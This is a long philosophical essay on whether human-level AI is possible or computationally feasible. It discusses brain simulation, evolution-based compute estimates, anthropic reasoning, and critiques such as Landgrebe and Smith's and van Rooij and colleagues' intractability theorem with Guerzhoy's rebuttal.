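Some critics think intelligence consists in finding and using abstractions, which agents have to do because their resources are limited. An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need rules of thumb and has no reason to ignore details or treat similar situations alike. If the critics are right, an analysis that removes the limits also removes what it was supposed to explain. They add that scaling down an ideal agent to make it practical doesn't help, because the remaining guarantees are too weak to be meaningful. AIXItl, which is still far too slow to use, is an example.

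Shannon's paper offers some support for this view. He imagined a game between two players with unlimited intellect. They would choose colours and look at the pieces, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. To such players, an extra pawn that is just enough to win is worth as much as an extra queen. Concepts such as an exposed king or a difficult win are useful only to players who cannot see to the end of the game. A perfect player would also have no reason to prefer one drawing move to another, even if one set a trap that most human opponents would fall into. The exact solution therefore leaves out most of what people call skill at chess.

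Defenders can reply that an unbounded solution is meant to describe the task, and that people need such a description to judge a rule of thumb. In chess, for example, counting a queen as nine pawns is a good rule to the extent that it helps predict who will win.

The task can also include limits on the computer. Russell and Subramanian's chess computer, which has eight megabytes of memory, is an easy case. Given a fixed set of opponents, an unbounded procedure could run every program that fits in the memory, play each one under tournament rules and keep the one with the best average result. The search would need an unlimited computer, but the program it found would run on the chess computer and would probably rely on abstractions.

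Analysis that assumes unlimited computing power can define the best program for a limited machine. But it does not show which abstractions that program uses or how to find them with less searching, which is what the critics want a theory of intelligence to explain.

### Whether language models are a counterexample

Machines can succeed at part of a task before anyone has a general solution. Shannon mentions that in 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a device that could always force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that ending and did not need a search tree, but Torres y Quevedo had to know the rules before he could build them into the machine.

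The developers of language models did not know such rules for most of what their models do. Shannon listed translation among the tasks that machines might perform one day, and language models now translate, summarise documents and answer questions. Nobody had written a program that would produce good summaries, even on a computer with unlimited power, or defined exactly what a good summary is. This looks like a clear case of people solving a problem without first understanding what it required.

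The best reply is that the developers did specify a task, which was to predict the next token of a text. That task has an unbounded solution, which is to try every possible setting of the network's weights and keep the one that best predicts a large collection of text not used for training. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) settings, a number with almost five billion digits. Gradient descent is a substitute that needs far less computation, much as looking a few moves ahead in chess needs far less than exhaustive search. Translation came as a by-product, because some texts appear alongside their translations, and a program that can translate predicts them better.

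This reply works for prediction, but even on its account, nobody had to define a good translation or a good summary to get a machine that produces them. Arbital's logical point still holds, because a trained network is itself a program and would also run on an unlimited computer. But the developers obtained that program without being able to state it beforehand. To conclude that people cannot build a machine for a task until they can state an unbounded solution is to repeat Poe's mistake of treating a gap in human understanding as a limit on what machines can do.

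The charge of confusion is harder to dismiss. Predicting text and giving good answers are different tasks, and a perfect predictor would reproduce any mistake that most writers make. Developers therefore train their models further on people's ratings of the answers. The raters do the job of the "move-goodness" module by supplying a score that nobody has defined. This works as long as people can recognise a good answer. It is much less reliable for a task like designing a successor AI, where raters may be unable to tell a good proposal from one that only looks good and have no exact definition to check their ratings against.

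## Brains and evolution as proof of possibility

People have general intelligence, so no theorem is needed to show that it can exist. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives this as the reason to expect machines to match people eventually: the problem "must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar comparison with flight, pointing out that birds, bats and insects had shown it to be possible long before people managed it.

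A working example is stronger evidence than a formal existence proof because it also shows what resources are sufficient. Nash's proof establishes that a winning strategy exists in Hex, but it puts no useful limit on the computation needed to find the moves. A human brain answers questions in seconds and runs on about 20 watts. Over the first twenty years of life, it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, including the energy for learning a language and going to school. General intelligence is therefore physically possible with modest amounts of time, matter and energy.

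But this bound applies to nerve tissue, and it leaves out the time and resources needed to arrive at the design. It also doesn't show how to build an equivalent system. Someone who bought a sealed box that played perfect chess would know that a fast method existed and could measure how much electricity it used, but still could not write the program.

The resources a brain uses are not a minimum either. Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything people do at a glance takes no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A chip can perform billions of sequential steps a second, and some tasks need much less computation when done that way. He also estimates that brains use about half a million times more energy than the theoretical minimum for their computation. He concludes that a good enough designer could match a brain with less computation than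 a brain uses. He may be right, but the reduction is available only to someone who has such a design.

### From brains to computers

To get from brains to computers, people usually rely on a physical argument:

1. A brain is a physical system.
2. A computer can simulate any physical system.
3. Therefore a computer could do whatever a brain does.

The Church–Turing thesis is about what a person could calculate by following rules. The second step, from the physicist David Deutsch, is a principle about nature. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that can exist with finite resources. Ordinary Turing machines do not satisfy this principle even in classical physics, because quantities such as position vary continuously, while a Turing machine works with separate symbols.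 Deutsch therefore proposed a universal quantum computer.

Quanta Magazine (2015) gives a revised version of this Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It requires only that a simulation can be made as accurate as desired, but adds that the simulation must be efficient. According to the magazine, nobody has derived this version from the laws of physics, partly because physicists do not yet know all of those laws. They have no agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, so they cannot say whether computers could simulate an evaporating black hole.

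Deutsch has described the universality of computation as more settled than that. A LessWrong post, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes him as saying that it was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s. Any such proof has to assume that quantum theory describes nature correctly, so it cannot rule out undiscovered physics. But the argument about brains needs much less than the full principle. It fails only if thinking depends on a process that computers cannot simulate, and there is little evidence of one.

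The computing resources needed for the simulation depend on its level of detail. To store the exact quantum state of 300 particles that each have two possible states, an ordinary computer would need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A brain has about 10²⁶ particles. A quantum computer would avoid the exponential growth but would still need a vast number of components. Like exhaustive search in chess, simulating a brain at this level of detail is possible in theory but impractical.

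Simulating neurons would take much less computation. A simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (FLOP) for each second of activity, so 10¹¹ neurons, roughly a human brain, would take 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2011 could perform a hundred times as many. A model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1,200 times as much computation as the simple one, and a more detailed model takes thousands of times more than that. Nobody knows how much detail is enough, and all of these models would also require data on how the neurons are connected.

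Deutsch himself does not think that the principle shows anyone how to proceed. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that AGI (artificial general intelligence) must be possible because computation is universal, but that nobody is close to knowing what brains do to achieve their abilities and that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. On this view, the program exists, but nobody has the theory needed to write it. Developers have built language models without such a theory, so its absence is less of an obstacle than he assumed, provided that some other process can find the program.

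### Whether anyone could obtain a model of the brain

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, think that no process can. Their paper, from October 2026, defends a book in which they argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists, so they do not claim that the mind is anything beyond physics. They raise three objections to the physical argument:

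- The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem.
- Simulating a system requires its equations and its starting state. For a brain, this would mean specifying about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events. It would not be a model that could predict an open environment.

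The first objection is correct, but it does little to weaken the argument unless brains are among the exceptions to the principle. Landgrebe and Smith do not rely on that possibility. They accept that a computer could in principle simulate a complex system if someone knew its equations and starting state, and they say their thesis is compatible with this.

The important objection is therefore their second, the familiar demand that an existence argument show how people could find the procedure. It is convincing against a plan to copy a particular person's brain particle by particle. But a child's brain develops without anyone measuring its 10²⁶ particles. It grows from the instructions in the genome, with the help of the cell's machinery and an ordinary environment. One copy of the human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. Biologists cannot yet simulate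 that growth, but it shows that a general intelligence can develop without a starting state that specifies every particle.

The third objection conflicts with their definition of intelligence as the human brain's ability to respond adequately to unpredictable situations without preparation. An exact simulation of a brain, connected to the same senses and muscles, would respond the same way, whether or not it counted as a predictive model of the world. Even if it drifted from the original over time, it would still behave like a person after a slightly different day.

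These objections rest on Landgrebe and Smith's claim that complex systems, which include all living things, are non-ergodic, meaning that one long history does not show what happens on average across all possible histories. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has about half a per cent of the original stake left.

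They argue that in machine learning this means future cases will not resemble the training data, so good results in training do not guarantee good performance later. This is also their main reply to people who cite universal approximation, because a network may be able to represent any fixed function, but intelligent behaviour in an open world may not be one.

However, the lack of a guarantee does not imply failure. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a short program can simulate it exactly, and the calculation above predicts what will happen to most players. Landgrebe and Smith say that real complex systems lack the regular patterns that make the gamble so easy to analyse, but non-ergodicity alone does not establish this. They also expect future tests to show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost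 any long prompt is a new sequence, and language models answer many such prompts correctly.

The paper is more persuasive on test scores. It cites an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks developers had used to compare models. The audit found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems, and signs that models had seen some of the solutions in training. Seeing solutions in advance raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests cannot show that an ability is absent, and that their case for impossibility must rest on other arguments.

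### Whether a machine has to copy a brain

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already replied to the first edition of their book. He thinks the book confuses the claim that no mathematical method known today can model complex systems with the claim that no such method could ever exist. Only the second claim would make AGI mathematically impossible, and the book offers no proof of it comparable to Turing's for the halting problem. It cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics could happen, but Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

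The 2026 paper repeats the claim that people will never create the necessary mathematics, even with the optimisation algorithms that produce language models, but it does not supply the missing proof.

Still, a task can be logically possible but out of reach in practice, like factoring certain 400-digit numbers. If Landgrebe and Smith could show that suitable models will stay out of reach in this way, most people would think they had made their case, even if they hadn't shown that such models are logically impossible.

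Rapaport's more important reply is that AI does not need a model of the brain. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes simulation from emulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, and emulates it if it also uses the same procedure. For example, two sorting programs can put the same list in order by different methods. The book assumes that human-level AI requires emulating the human brain, but most AI researchers want only similar results.

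Rapaport also does not think that the results must be perfect. The book requires self-driving cars to have the reliability that mathematical proof provides, which human drivers lack. People understand puns and respond to emergencies imperfectly. They also use partial models of the world, and he argues that any thinker has to, because one that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He would count a machine as a success if its abilities fell anywhere within the human range.

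He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is with a ladder, and that no ladder is long enough. The comparison exposes the weak premise that only one method could work, but a critic can still ask what the other method is. If engineers do not copy the brain, its existence is weaker evidence that they will succeed, since they are looking for a different program that nobody has seen working. The brain by itself is little evidence of how hard such a program is to find.

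### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Evolution bears on that question because it produced a general intelligence without foresight. Random mutations produced variations, and natural selection preserved those that helped organisms survive and reproduce. Evolution could not have tried every possible genome. The number of possible genomes three billion letters long, with four options for each letter, has about 1.8 billion digits, while by one very rough estimate only 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Evolution could succeed only because, at least on Earth, small improvements led towards intelligence.

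Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers used this history to argue that people could build human-level AI within this century. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out one form of the argument roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. So producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
3. So it is not extremely hard for engineers.
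4. So engineers will probably do it before too long.

The third step needs evidence from outside biology that engineers can search at least as well as natural selection does. Another version of the argument avoids the need for this evidence by having engineers run an evolutionary search on computers, but then they need enough computing power to match natural selection.

Both forms depend on the second step, which has a less obvious problem. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence, just as they would if it did so on nearly every planet. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no one to notice the failure. Evolution's success on Earth might therefore have been extraordinary luck.

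### Two ways to reason about the selection effect

Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this effect. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up in one of these rooms, knowing this setup but not how the coin landed.

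Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who exists in the relevant group. Someone reasoning this way considers heads and tails equally likely before seeing a room number. After seeing a number between 1 and 10, they consider heads 100 times more likely than tails, because everyone would see such a number after heads but only one person in a hundred would after tails.

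The self-indication assumption adds that people should treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. On this view, the person starts out thinking that tails is 100 times more likely than heads. Finding a low room number cancels that advantage, and the two results become equally likely.

Under the self-indication assumption, anyone who began undecided about whether intelligence evolves easily should become almost certain that it does, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a person should keep betting ten billion dollars against a cent on this even after seeing strong biological evidence to the contrary. They add that the same reasoning makes people certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if they gave that any chance to begin with. People who find these conclusions unacceptable have to use the self-sampling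 assumption instead, under which the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way. They then have to use the details of Earth's history to settle the question.

### What the history of life still shows

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence and everything needed for it evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that similar abilities evolved again in other animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also developed impressive abilities on separate lines of descent. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore seems not to have required extraordinary luck.

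This evidence does not show how likely evolution was to produce neurons, or to develop human-level intelligence from simpler animal intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the origin of neurons could have been a very unlikely event. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by taking over the planet. Shulman and Bostrom add that octopuses and crows might use methods that could not be extended to human-level thought, just as superb chess programs cannot easily be adapted to other tasks.

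Timing is another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagined someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where others hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Some of the locks would normally take far longer than an hour. In successful attempts, each of these hard locks takes about the same time, even if one would take ten hours on average and another a million years, so the times do not show how hard each lock was. But the time left over at the end tends to be about as long as the time spent on each hard lock, so it shows roughly how many hard locks there were.

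The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for about another billion. If intelligence needed n very unlikely successive steps to evolve, a planet where it did evolve would have about a 0.8ⁿ chance of completing them in the first four-fifths of the available time. That is 21 per cent for seven steps, the figure that Hanson calculated, but only about 1 per cent for 20 steps and one in five billion for 100. The timing is therefore consistent with a handful of such steps, but not with hundreds. The same model makes it unlikely that more than one such step has occurred in the six million years since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated.

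The physicist Brandon Carter drew a less encouraging conclusion from the same dates. The typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, intelligence would probably have appeared early in the Earth's history, which it did not. A much longer time is therefore more likely, which would mean that most planets like the Earth never produce intelligence.

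Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under the self-sampling assumption the evidence is mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the evolutionary argument. That seems fair, because the evolutionary record is evidence against the idea that luck was needed at every stage. This evidence is strongest for the stages after nervous systems appeared, which are probably the most relevant to AI. However, the record cannot rule out that at least one stage depended on enormous luck.

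### How much computation evolution used

Even if luck played no part, repeating evolution's search on computers could take too much computing power. Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons alive at one time. They took 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, a generous figure for most insects, and multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They then asked how much computing power it would take to simulate a billion years of activity in one year. The table gives the answer for each neuron model they list.

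| Neuron model | FLOP per neuron per second | FLOP per second for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons simulated in groups | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments per neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Their range for the required speed starts at 10³¹ FLOP per second, but the computing requirements they list imply at least 10³⁴. The leading supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would take about 120 years to reach even 10³⁴.

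Engineers could avoid much of this work, because natural selection also shaped immune systems and digestion, kept producing mutations that had always been fatal, and often penalised larger brains because they need more food. Better-designed searches might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom say they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. But a search may also need extra computation to simulate a realistic world in which to test its creatures, whereas natural selection used the real one. And if intelligence evolved on Earth only through unusual luck, a reliable search would have to include the equivalent of evolution on many planets.

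In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra put the computation done by evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This is slightly below the lowest estimate in the table and equals about one operation every three seconds for each of the 10²⁵ neurons. If a chip performs 10¹² operations per joule of energy, about what current AI chips achieve, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as the world now consumes in more than a hundred million years. Such a computation would break no law of physics, but nobody could carry it out with today's technology.

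The largest published estimate for a single AI training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times larger. If the largest run grew fourfold every year, it would reach that figure in about 24 years.

Cotra used the evolution figure as a very high estimate, and her report also estimated the computation needed to train a neural network about as large as a brain. According to *Biological Anchors*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the dispute, the report gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

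Yudkowsky rejects all forecasts of this type. He says that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed is almost no guide to the amount the other will need. He points out that a brain uses 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts. Moravec made a similar mistake in 1988, when he estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers were fast enough by then, but nobody knew what program to run on them.

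Yudkowsky argued that estimates based on evolution's computation, such as an earlier one of about 10⁴³ operations, are predictably too high. His reason is that people would repeat evolution if they had no idea how to design a mind, but they can expect to learn methods that need less computation. He makes the same criticism of Cotra's report, although it did allow for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a given task halves every two to three years. He doubts that algorithmic progress can be treated as a steady reduction of this kind. If it could, he says, a program limited to the methods of 2006 would have needed only 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that beat top professionals in 2016, to play Go at a professional level.

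Even if most of this is true, evolution's computation can still serve as an upper bound. If a search of 10⁴¹ FLOP would reliably produce general intelligence, engineers need no more than that, even if they work differently. But the selection effect makes it doubtful that such a search would be reliable, and the bound is so far above any feasible computation that it has little practical use.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that most of the report's contested assumptions held up, including the idea that larger training runs would keep producing more capable models, but that its forecast of AGI around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The forecast turned out too late, as Yudkowsky's objection implied it would, though many of the report's other critics fared worse than the report did.

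Language models can already do many things that took evolution all of that computation to achieve, and their training runs were trillions of times smaller. The comparison is not quite fair, because the models learn from text that people wrote. Evolution had no such text, and estimates of a training run's computation leave out the computation used to evolve the writers' brains.

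## Arguments that human-level AI is computationally out of reach

The success of language models does not settle whether the same methods can reach human-level ability. Critics questioned predictions of human-level AI long before language models existed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council. He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of a problem that a program can succeed in a demonstration and fail on a problem of realistic size. For example, a driver can make five deliveries in 120 different orders, but 15 deliveries in about 1.3 trillion.

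The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the belief that early successes had put researchers on a continuous path to human-level AI. He credited this objection to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who warned that getting a machine to do something badly is usually a much shorter step than improving it until it does it well. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared the belief to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

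Bar-Hillel went further than this warning justified. In 1960 he argued that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. He thought the idea of giving a machine so much general knowledge was absurd. Language models have since learned much of it from text, and they translate the sentence with little trouble. Bar-Hillel had not proved that machine translation would fail, though he was right that the programs of his day were no evidence that it would eventually succeed.

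### From possible in principle to feasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that human-level AI is computationally out of reach. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as people do. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread," and object that the AI industry treats the theoretical possibility of such an algorithm as if it showed that engineers can build one, and will do so soon.

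They find the same mistake in a 1957 speech by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI. Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

This criticism needs no new mathematics, because exhaustive search in chess already shows that a procedure can exist without being feasible. But van Rooij and colleagues also make the stronger claim that they have proved that building a human-like system by machine learning is intractable, even under ideal conditions.

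### The Ingenia theorem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by learning from examples of human behaviour. She has several advantages over real engineers:

- Her examples contain no errors, and she can collect as many as she has time for.
- She can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- She knows that a suitable algorithm exists.
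- Her result only has to be slightly better than random behaviour, and her method only has to succeed occasionally.

Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Situations are strings of n bits, so n measures how complicated they can be. The source of the examples is a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Her task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A such that

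Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n),

where s is a random situation from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be acceptable, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. Her method must produce such a program with a probability of at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

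These requirements are very modest. Suppose n is 100 and there are 1,024 possible behaviours, four of which are acceptable in each situation. Random behaviour is then acceptable 0.39 per cent of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n², A has to behave acceptably only 0.40 per cent of the time, and the method has to find such an A only once in 10,000 attempts.

The theorem also holds if every program under consideration runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding a good program, not in running it. Existence arguments usually leave out how to find one.

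To show that the task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues use an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It starts with a source of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

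The problem is to decide which case holds. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the best program in the chance case beats a coin toss by at most one in 10³⁰. Despite the large difference between the two cases, telling them apart is hard, because data that a short program predicts perfectly can look random to anyone who does not have the program. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

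The proof then shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a learning method M that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its pairs to M, as if each x were a situation and each y a person's behaviour. Set K equal to k.
3. Test the program that M produces on new pairs and count its correct predictions.
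4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so M will sometimes find one. If M succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that 100,000 attempts all fail is about 1 in 22,000. In the chance case, no good program exists. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, and it runs in polynomial time. It would be a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which most theorists believe is impossible even for algorithms that use random choices. If they are right, M does not exist.

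### What they conclude from it

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human behaviour may work for trivially simple situations but would take astronomical amounts of time and data at realistic levels of complexity. They argue that the task should be even harder for real engineers, who have worse data and higher aims than Dr. Ingenia, the paper's hypothetical engineer. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that looks human-like only until someone tests it properly.

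They also argue that engineers could not avoid the problem by building abilities such as language and reasoning separately. A practical way to build the parts and join them would also be a practical way to build the whole, which the theorem is supposed to rule out.

On this view, anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must prove that a practical procedure for finding it exists and that they have that procedure. This is a fair demand of someone who claims success is guaranteed, but it is too much to ask of someone who only thinks success is likely, since engineers regularly build things without first proving they will succeed.

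The conclusion about existing systems is doubtful even if the theorem applies to human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues say that these systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, which requires only beating random behaviour by a small margin. By the earlier rough estimate for Block's conversation table, a random string of 100 characters would be sensible text less than once in 10¹¹⁰ attempts. A language model that gave an acceptable reply one time in a hundred would beat that by almost a full percentage point, a hundred times the margin in the example with n = 100. Strictly speaking, the standard applies only when n is large enough, with no limit on how large that may be, so no finite set of tests could show that a system fails it.

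They add that their theorem fits what people observe, such as shortages of good training data and systems that do badly in rigorous tests. Those observations would also fit a difficult but solvable engineering problem. They also suggest attributing every sign of human-like behaviour to careless testing, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against their conclusion.

### Guerzhoy's reply

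The most serious objection is to the proof itself. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from.

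The switch happens in the second step of the reduction. Dr. Ingenia's method M only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof uses pairs from an arbitrary mathematical puzzle. M might work very well on the data it was designed for and still fail on the puzzle, so that failure would not be evidence about whether M could learn to behave like a person.

The proof works if M has to learn from every such distribution, which is how the paper's appendix defines the task. But the theorem then shows only that no fast method can learn every function that is easy to compute. Theorists have known results of this kind since the 1980s. Cryptographers, for example, design functions that a computer can evaluate quickly with a secret key but whose outputs look random to anyone without it. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is like the output of such a function.

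Human behaviour has a lot of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of the game, and the photographs people respond to contain edges, surfaces and objects in regular arrangements. A learning method can use these regularities, whereas the theorem allows distributions that have none.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would imply that some learnable tasks are intractable. The proof uses no facts about people, so someone could replace "human behaviour" with "labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The theorem would then imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. To show that ImageNet is not an exception, he adds that the proof would apply equally to a task that is certainly easy, learning whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128 on a scale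 from 0 to 255. A program can do this by adding up the pixel values and dividing by their number.

He compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because it belongs to a hard class. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to choose values for true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. SAT is NP-complete, but there is a fast method for puzzles in which each condition mentions at most two variables. This is because a condition such as "x or y" means that y must be true whenever x is false, and a program can follow chains of such consequences. So someone who claims that a particular puzzle is hard has to examine that puzzle, and someone who claims that human behaviour is intractable to learn has to use facts about human behaviour to show it.

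This also undermines the argument that real engineers must face a harder task than Dr. Ingenia. Van Rooij and colleagues give her better data and a lower target, but they also require her to be able to learn from every distribution, which real engineers don't have to do. The real task could therefore be easier than hers.

### Whether anyone could repair the proof

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The existing restriction, that a polynomial-time program can generate the examples, is reasonable for anyone who thinks human thinking is tractable. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has presented this restriction as significant, but replies that it is far too weak because it still allows distributions made up largely of meaningless strings that people would be unlikely to produce.

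One could also argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so examples of their behaviour include the outputs of functions that are impossible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that people can do little of this in their heads and usually need pen and paper. If the examples include what they write down, learning may become much easier, as it does when a network learns parity from worked steps. If the examples leave it out, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and this doesn't show that they lack general intelligence.

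It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use known algorithms or close variants of them, and the training data could contain programs for these.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the same data. A method whose assumptions suit human behaviour might succeed where a search without assumptions would be hopeless. Convolutional networks, which succeeded on ImageNet, have such assumptions built in, including that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Guerzhoy says inductive bias is a challenge for future proofs, not the error in the existing one.

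He does not claim to have proved the opposite. Nobody has shown that the structure of human behaviour makes it tractable to learn, and people may never find the right inductive biases. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable.

### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists. They write that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI, and cite the 2024 theorem as an established result without defending the disputed step. In Radboud University's press release about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The word "never" goes beyond even the original theorem, which depends on an unproven assumption about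 NP-hard problems and concerns how the computing resources required grow as situations become more complicated.

Much of the article is about a different question, whether AI systems explain how people think. Guest gives the example of tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone knew what caused the tides. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem. A machine could match people at every task and still work so differently that psychologists learned little from it. The argument is not evidence that engineers cannot build such a machine.

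The criticism of existence arguments is sound even without the theorem, but a flaw in an argument that human-level AI is feasible is not evidence that it is infeasible. Showing infeasibility would require a proof about human behaviour, or at least strong evidence that it is one of the hard cases, and van Rooij and colleagues have provided neither.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim. His examples include the physicist Roger Penrose's use of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots", and an argument about meaning by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller.

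| Type of limit | Claim about human-level use of language | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | No program can produce it | Penrose on Gödel's theorems |
| Complexity | Some program can produce it, but every such program takes too long | Fodor on the frame problem |
| Learnability | A fast program exists, but language models cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | van Rooij and colleagues |
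| Capacity | Language models cannot represent such a program | "stochastic parrots" |
| Category error | It is not a kind of computation at all | Bender and Koller on meaning |

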